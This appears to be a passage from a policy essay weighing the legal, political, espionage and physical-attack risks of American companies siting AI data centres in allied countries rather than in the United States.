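The rule treated sites in Norway as much safer than sites in the Gulf, but not as substitutes for American ones. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before it took effect.

Collins and Bronk want the United States to build more data centres abroad. China has a larger electricity grid with capacity to spare, and it builds power stations and transmission lines faster than American utilities can. Data centres in other countries would help the United States keep up. They propose that American and allied export banks finance data centres and power stations together, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese equipment, as many did on Huawei's for their 5G networks. By one estimate, removing Huawei equipment from German networks would cost almost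 $2.5 billion.

The paper is mostly about Southeast Asia and the Gulf, where Chinese companies might rent American chips over the internet, so it offers little evidence about Britain or Norway. One of its historical examples is more relevant. In 1941 the US government helped Bolivia nationalise an airline founded by Germans and replace its German managers. The German shareholders received a fair market price. The US government welcomed a host government's power over foreign property when the owners came from an enemy state. Norway blocked a Russian takeover of Bergen Engines with the same law that could stop an American data centre, so the United States would lose some protection against hostile owners if its allies gave up these powers.

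The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is more cautious. Its scoping paper, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), identifies espionage, foreign jurisdiction, dependency and physical attack as the main risks. It warns that even close allies' legal and intelligence systems do not always serve American interests. If American companies came to rely on clusters abroad, host states could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute.

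The Brookings paper examines which kinds of computing work can safely go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than rejecting foreign sites. It opens a nine-month project partly funded by Google's charitable arm, and does not yet estimate how likely any of the risks are.

### Trump's threat and Marles's reply

On 20 November 2026 President Trump told reporters that the government would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries, then said that they could, but would pay "a tremendous tax". He admitted that he had not discussed the idea with officials and gave no details or starting date (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). His stated reason was that "China will take all of them". He also insisted that the most advanced AI must stay in American hands (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers,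 Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside*).

Trump named Finland, where Google had announced a $15 billion investment in three data centres. China seems unlikely to be able to take them, since Finland is a NATO member and can screen foreign buyers. The argument is more plausible for countries with close ties to China, but Trump did not limit the threat to those.

Only Congress can impose federal taxes, as Bragg (2026) pointed out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency economic powers to impose tariffs, which makes judges less likely to accept a tax on the same basis. The administration could obstruct a foreign site more easily by refusing export licences for its chips. No detailed tax proposal appears to have followed by early December. It is also unclear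 whether a tax would cover data centres that American companies only lease, according to Information Age. Anthropic plans to lease its sites at Point Tupper and Western Downs, so the tax might not apply to them.

Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, replied two days later that American companies have good reason to want spare capacity abroad, because keeping all their infrastructure in one country makes it vulnerable. In September he had gone further, telling reporters that the presence of American AI developers in Australia was a kind of extension of the alliance, comparable to the presence of American forces (Minister for Defence, *Doorstop, Washington DC*, 2026).

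Marles has an obvious interest in attracting the investment, but the argument about spare capacity could still be right. Its strength depends on what could stop the machines in the United States, and one possibility is an order from Washington.

### What Washington can order at home

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president unusual power over American industry. Congress has to renew most of the Act every few years. As it stood in February 2026, the president could make a company accept an order and fill it before any other customer's if that was "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The president does not have to declare an emergency first. The Act covers services as well as goods, and its definition of national defence includes the protection of critical infrastructure.

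If the test-case cluster were in Texas, the Defense Department could therefore order a third of its capacity for military research. The operator could charge its normal price, so the department would pay roughly the $1.4 billion a year it costs to provide that share. Allied governments would generally need a sale, a supply crisis, an emergency or a war before they could do the same, so on this point an American company has more freedom in Norway than in Texas.

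The Act also protects a company from claims for damages if it breaks other contracts to fill the government's order. If a British hospital were renting some of the machines in Texas, it could be moved behind the government in the queue and be unable to claim damages from the company.

The regulations under the Act let companies refuse some orders. A supplier can normally reject an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms of sale. It can also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. An AI company that uses a cluster only to train its own models might rely on this exception, but the Commerce Department can override all three. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order.

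The president can also use the Act to demand information. In 2023 the Biden administration relied on it to make companies report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Act would be a poor basis for orders about a cluster with only American owners and customers. But large AI companies have foreign users and often foreign investors, so the president could forbid them to serve a particular country or take money from it. The Act exempts "informational materials", and courts relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped the first attempt to ban TikTok. An AI company could try to argue that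 the exemption also covers what its model writes.

The US president can requisition property only in narrow circumstances. The Defense Production Act originally allowed requisition, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. If the country is at war or war is imminent, other laws let the president take over a factory that refuses military orders or close facilities for wire communication. These laws predate data centres, and a court might not apply them to one.

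In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. British ministers got new powers from Parliament within a day in the British steel case, but an American president cannot count on Congress to act that quickly, which gives the owner of a data centre in Texas some protection.

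The United States also sets conditions when foreigners buy American companies. In June 2025 it let Nippon Steel of Japan buy U.S. Steel only after getting a "golden share", which gives the president a veto over moving the headquarters and certain other decisions. These terms are at least as intrusive as those Britain imposed on IonQ, so a foreign investor in the Texas cluster could expect similar treatment.

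### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 showed how Washington might use such powers against an AI company. Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the department from using Anthropic's model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of that week to agree.

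The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act or label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if the company refused. That label is meant to keep out suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the label implied that Claude was a danger, while using the Act implied that it was essential to national security.

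Anthropic did not give in, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Because the department chose the designation, no court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to drop its terms of use. Anthropic would have had a fair argument that the Act could not, based on the regulations on normal terms of sale. Its argument would have been stronger if the department had demanded a retrained model without safeguards, because Anthropic did not sell one.

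Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, provisionally blocked the government's measures and found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

Hegseth's measures targeted Anthropic as a company and would have applied in the same way if all its chips had been in Norway. The same was true of the Commerce Department's licensing order in June.

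American courts did act quickly. Judge Lin ruled within about three weeks of the formal designation, while FTDI's owner waited eight months for a judgment in London and TikTok waited fourteen months in Canada. A company that cares most about fast review might prefer the United States, even though the American government has issued more sudden orders.

### One government or two

A common argument for building at home is that a domestic site is subject to one government and an allied site to two. This is correct if only national governments are counted. Building in Norway adds the Norwegian government's authority over the site without removing the US government's.

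But a data centre in the United States is also subject to state and local governments. Voters in 13 states decided 53 ballot measures on data centres in 2026 and favoured limits on development in 52 of them, according to Bragg. Some counties have already stopped new construction. A 2025 Texas law requires large new data centres to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in a power emergency. The Texas cluster is therefore subject to three governments (federal, state and county), while Point Tupper is subject to four (Washington, Ottawa, Nova Scotia and the local council). The allied site still has one more government to deal with, but the difference is proportionally smaller than when only national governments are counted.

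The number of governments that can intervene is also a poor guide to how often each one does. In 2026 the US government cut off two leading models and tried to exclude their developer from federal work. No allied government is known to have shut down or seized an AI data centre. Most of the leading companies and their machines are American, so Washington has had more occasions to act, and a single year is a short record. Even so, the risk of intervention by an allied government seems smaller than the risk of intervention by Washington, which a company would still face if it kept its data centres in Texas.

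Allied governments sometimes give American technology companies orders that Washington dislikes. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups that Apple itself could not read. Apple stopped offering that type of encryption to new British customers. After months of American pressure, the US director of national intelligence said in August that Britain had dropped the demand. Within weeks, however, newspapers reported a new order limited to British users. An American AI company with a cluster in Britain could receive a similar order and might not be allowed to tell anyone.

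Washington's objection is a strong one here, since it has no vote in the British cabinet and may not learn of the order. For the British public, the same argument favours a British site, because voters can remove ministers who give orders to a data centre in Britain but have no say over an order in Washington that cuts off a service from Texas. When a reporter mentioned the trouble over Anthropic to Marles in September, he answered that Australia needed access to AI and also "agency". Australia hopes to bring the machines under a second government's authority by hosting them.

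The company may find the host government useful in some disputes with Washington. If the Defense Department demanded a third of its computing power, the company could reply that its machines in Norway were serving customers there and that the Norwegian cabinet might forbid a change. That reply would be risky, because the US government could respond with measures much harsher than a priority order.

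### Spies and hidden investors

An ally's security service may worry about its country's data centres as much as Washington does. In November 2026 Mike Burgess, head of the Australian intelligence agency ASIO, described data centres as "equal hype, opportunity, and threat". He gave the example of a foreign state that secretly invests in a project to control it, and so gains physical or remote access to its technology and stored information. This account comes from Astro Awani's *Ketua perisik Australia beri amaran pusat data berisiko dedah maklumat sensitif*, which carries a Malaysian news agency's report based on Russian state media coverage of Burgess's interviews. Marles said new data centres give foreign states another way to interfere.

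Ownership rules help only if officials know who the investors are, and the United States has come as close to missing a purchase as Britain did with FTDI. In 2022 a company with Chinese owners bought land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and used it for cryptocurrency mining. The American screening committee learned of the purchase from a member of the public, and President Biden ordered a sale only in May 2024. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, a Lawfare article excerpted under the same title by lamplighter (2026), uses the Wyoming case to introduce a less familiar danger. American and Chinese companies often rent space in the same building, where a spy may not need a complicated hack to reach a neighbour's data.

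A company can avoid that problem by taking a whole building, as a tenant of the test-case cluster would. Choosing a particular country would not protect it from most other methods of espionage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of stealing a model. Many of them work over the internet or through an employee, so a badly protected cluster in Texas would be an easier target than a well-protected one in Norway.

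Physical access still matters, and the host state's own agencies can get it most easily. The United States shares intelligence very closely with Britain, Canada and Australia, and cooperates with Norway and Japan. Those governments would risk a great deal by stealing a model from an American company. They might be more willing to take that risk if Washington had just cut off their access to the same model.

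### Physical attack

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The strikes cut the power supply and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further damage. According to the Brookings paper, Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence operations. Owners can add thick walls and anti-drone systems, but these are expensive and may not stop a long series of cheap drones. A few hits on transformers or cooling equipment can shut down an entire cluster.

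Mehdi Paryavi, founder of the International Data Center Authority, argues that data centres have become high-priority military targets and that Europe should change how it builds them (Kitson, 2026, *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets*). However, exposure varies within Europe and among the other allies. Narvik is less than 500 kilometres from Russian territory, and Sakai is within range of North Korean missiles. Point Tupper and Western Downs are far from any likely enemy and probably not much easier to attack than Texas.

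Distance does not protect an American site from sabotage. In December 2022 gunfire at two substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 homes and businesses without power. A cluster in Texas with its own transformers behind a fence could be attacked in the same way. But an overseas site has an extra weak point in the undersea cables that link it to its engineers in the United States.

An American cluster could bring its host country danger as well as investment. When reporters asked Marles in September about fears that a larger American military presence would make Australia more of a target, he answered that the alliance protects Australians by deterring an attack. A data centre that served the American armed forces would raise the same fears. The United States has defence treaties with all five host states, so an enemy that bombed a cluster in any of them would risk war with the United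 States. However, Bahrain hosts the American navy's regional headquarters, and this did not deter Iran from attacking it.

### Keeping everything in one country

Marles's argument for building abroad is easiest to test with numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that three independent events could each stop a company's machines for a long time. In any year there is a 3% chance of an order from Washington that stops them everywhere, a 2% chance of an event that stops only those in America, and a 2% chance of one that stops only those in an allied country.

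If the company keeps everything in the United States, its chance of losing all its computing power in a year is:

1 − (0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 4.9%

If it moves half of its machines to the ally, it loses everything only when Washington gives the general order or when both local events happen in the same year. That chance is about 3.0%. But its chance of losing at least half rises to:

1 − (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 6.8%

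Marles is right that using a second country makes a total stoppage less likely, but it also makes a partial one more likely. The benefit is limited because an American company remains subject to its home government wherever it puts its machines. The larger that 3% becomes, the less the company gains by spreading them across countries.

Spare capacity abroad helps keep a service running, but storing the model's weights at a second site increases the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy. If each site has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, a company that stores them at two sites faces a chance of about 4%. An American official who worries mainly about theft and a company that worries mainly about interruptions could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about where to build.

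The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, replied to Marles that the argument about spare capacity "cuts both ways". Australia relies on a few foreign companies and has no backup of its own. The society's chief executive, Prins Ralston, said, "We have a lease." An American cluster in Queensland would do little to reduce this dependence if the US government could still withdraw the software. But the building, power supply and chips would at least be in Australia, where the Australian government could bargain over them.

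A company could reduce the risk of theft by training its newest models in Texas and using allied sites to run models it has already released. Rivals would gain less from stealing a released model, and the allied sites could keep serving customers if something stopped the American ones. The US government would probably accept this division more readily than any other, but it would probably not satisfy the Australian government, which wants to host training too.
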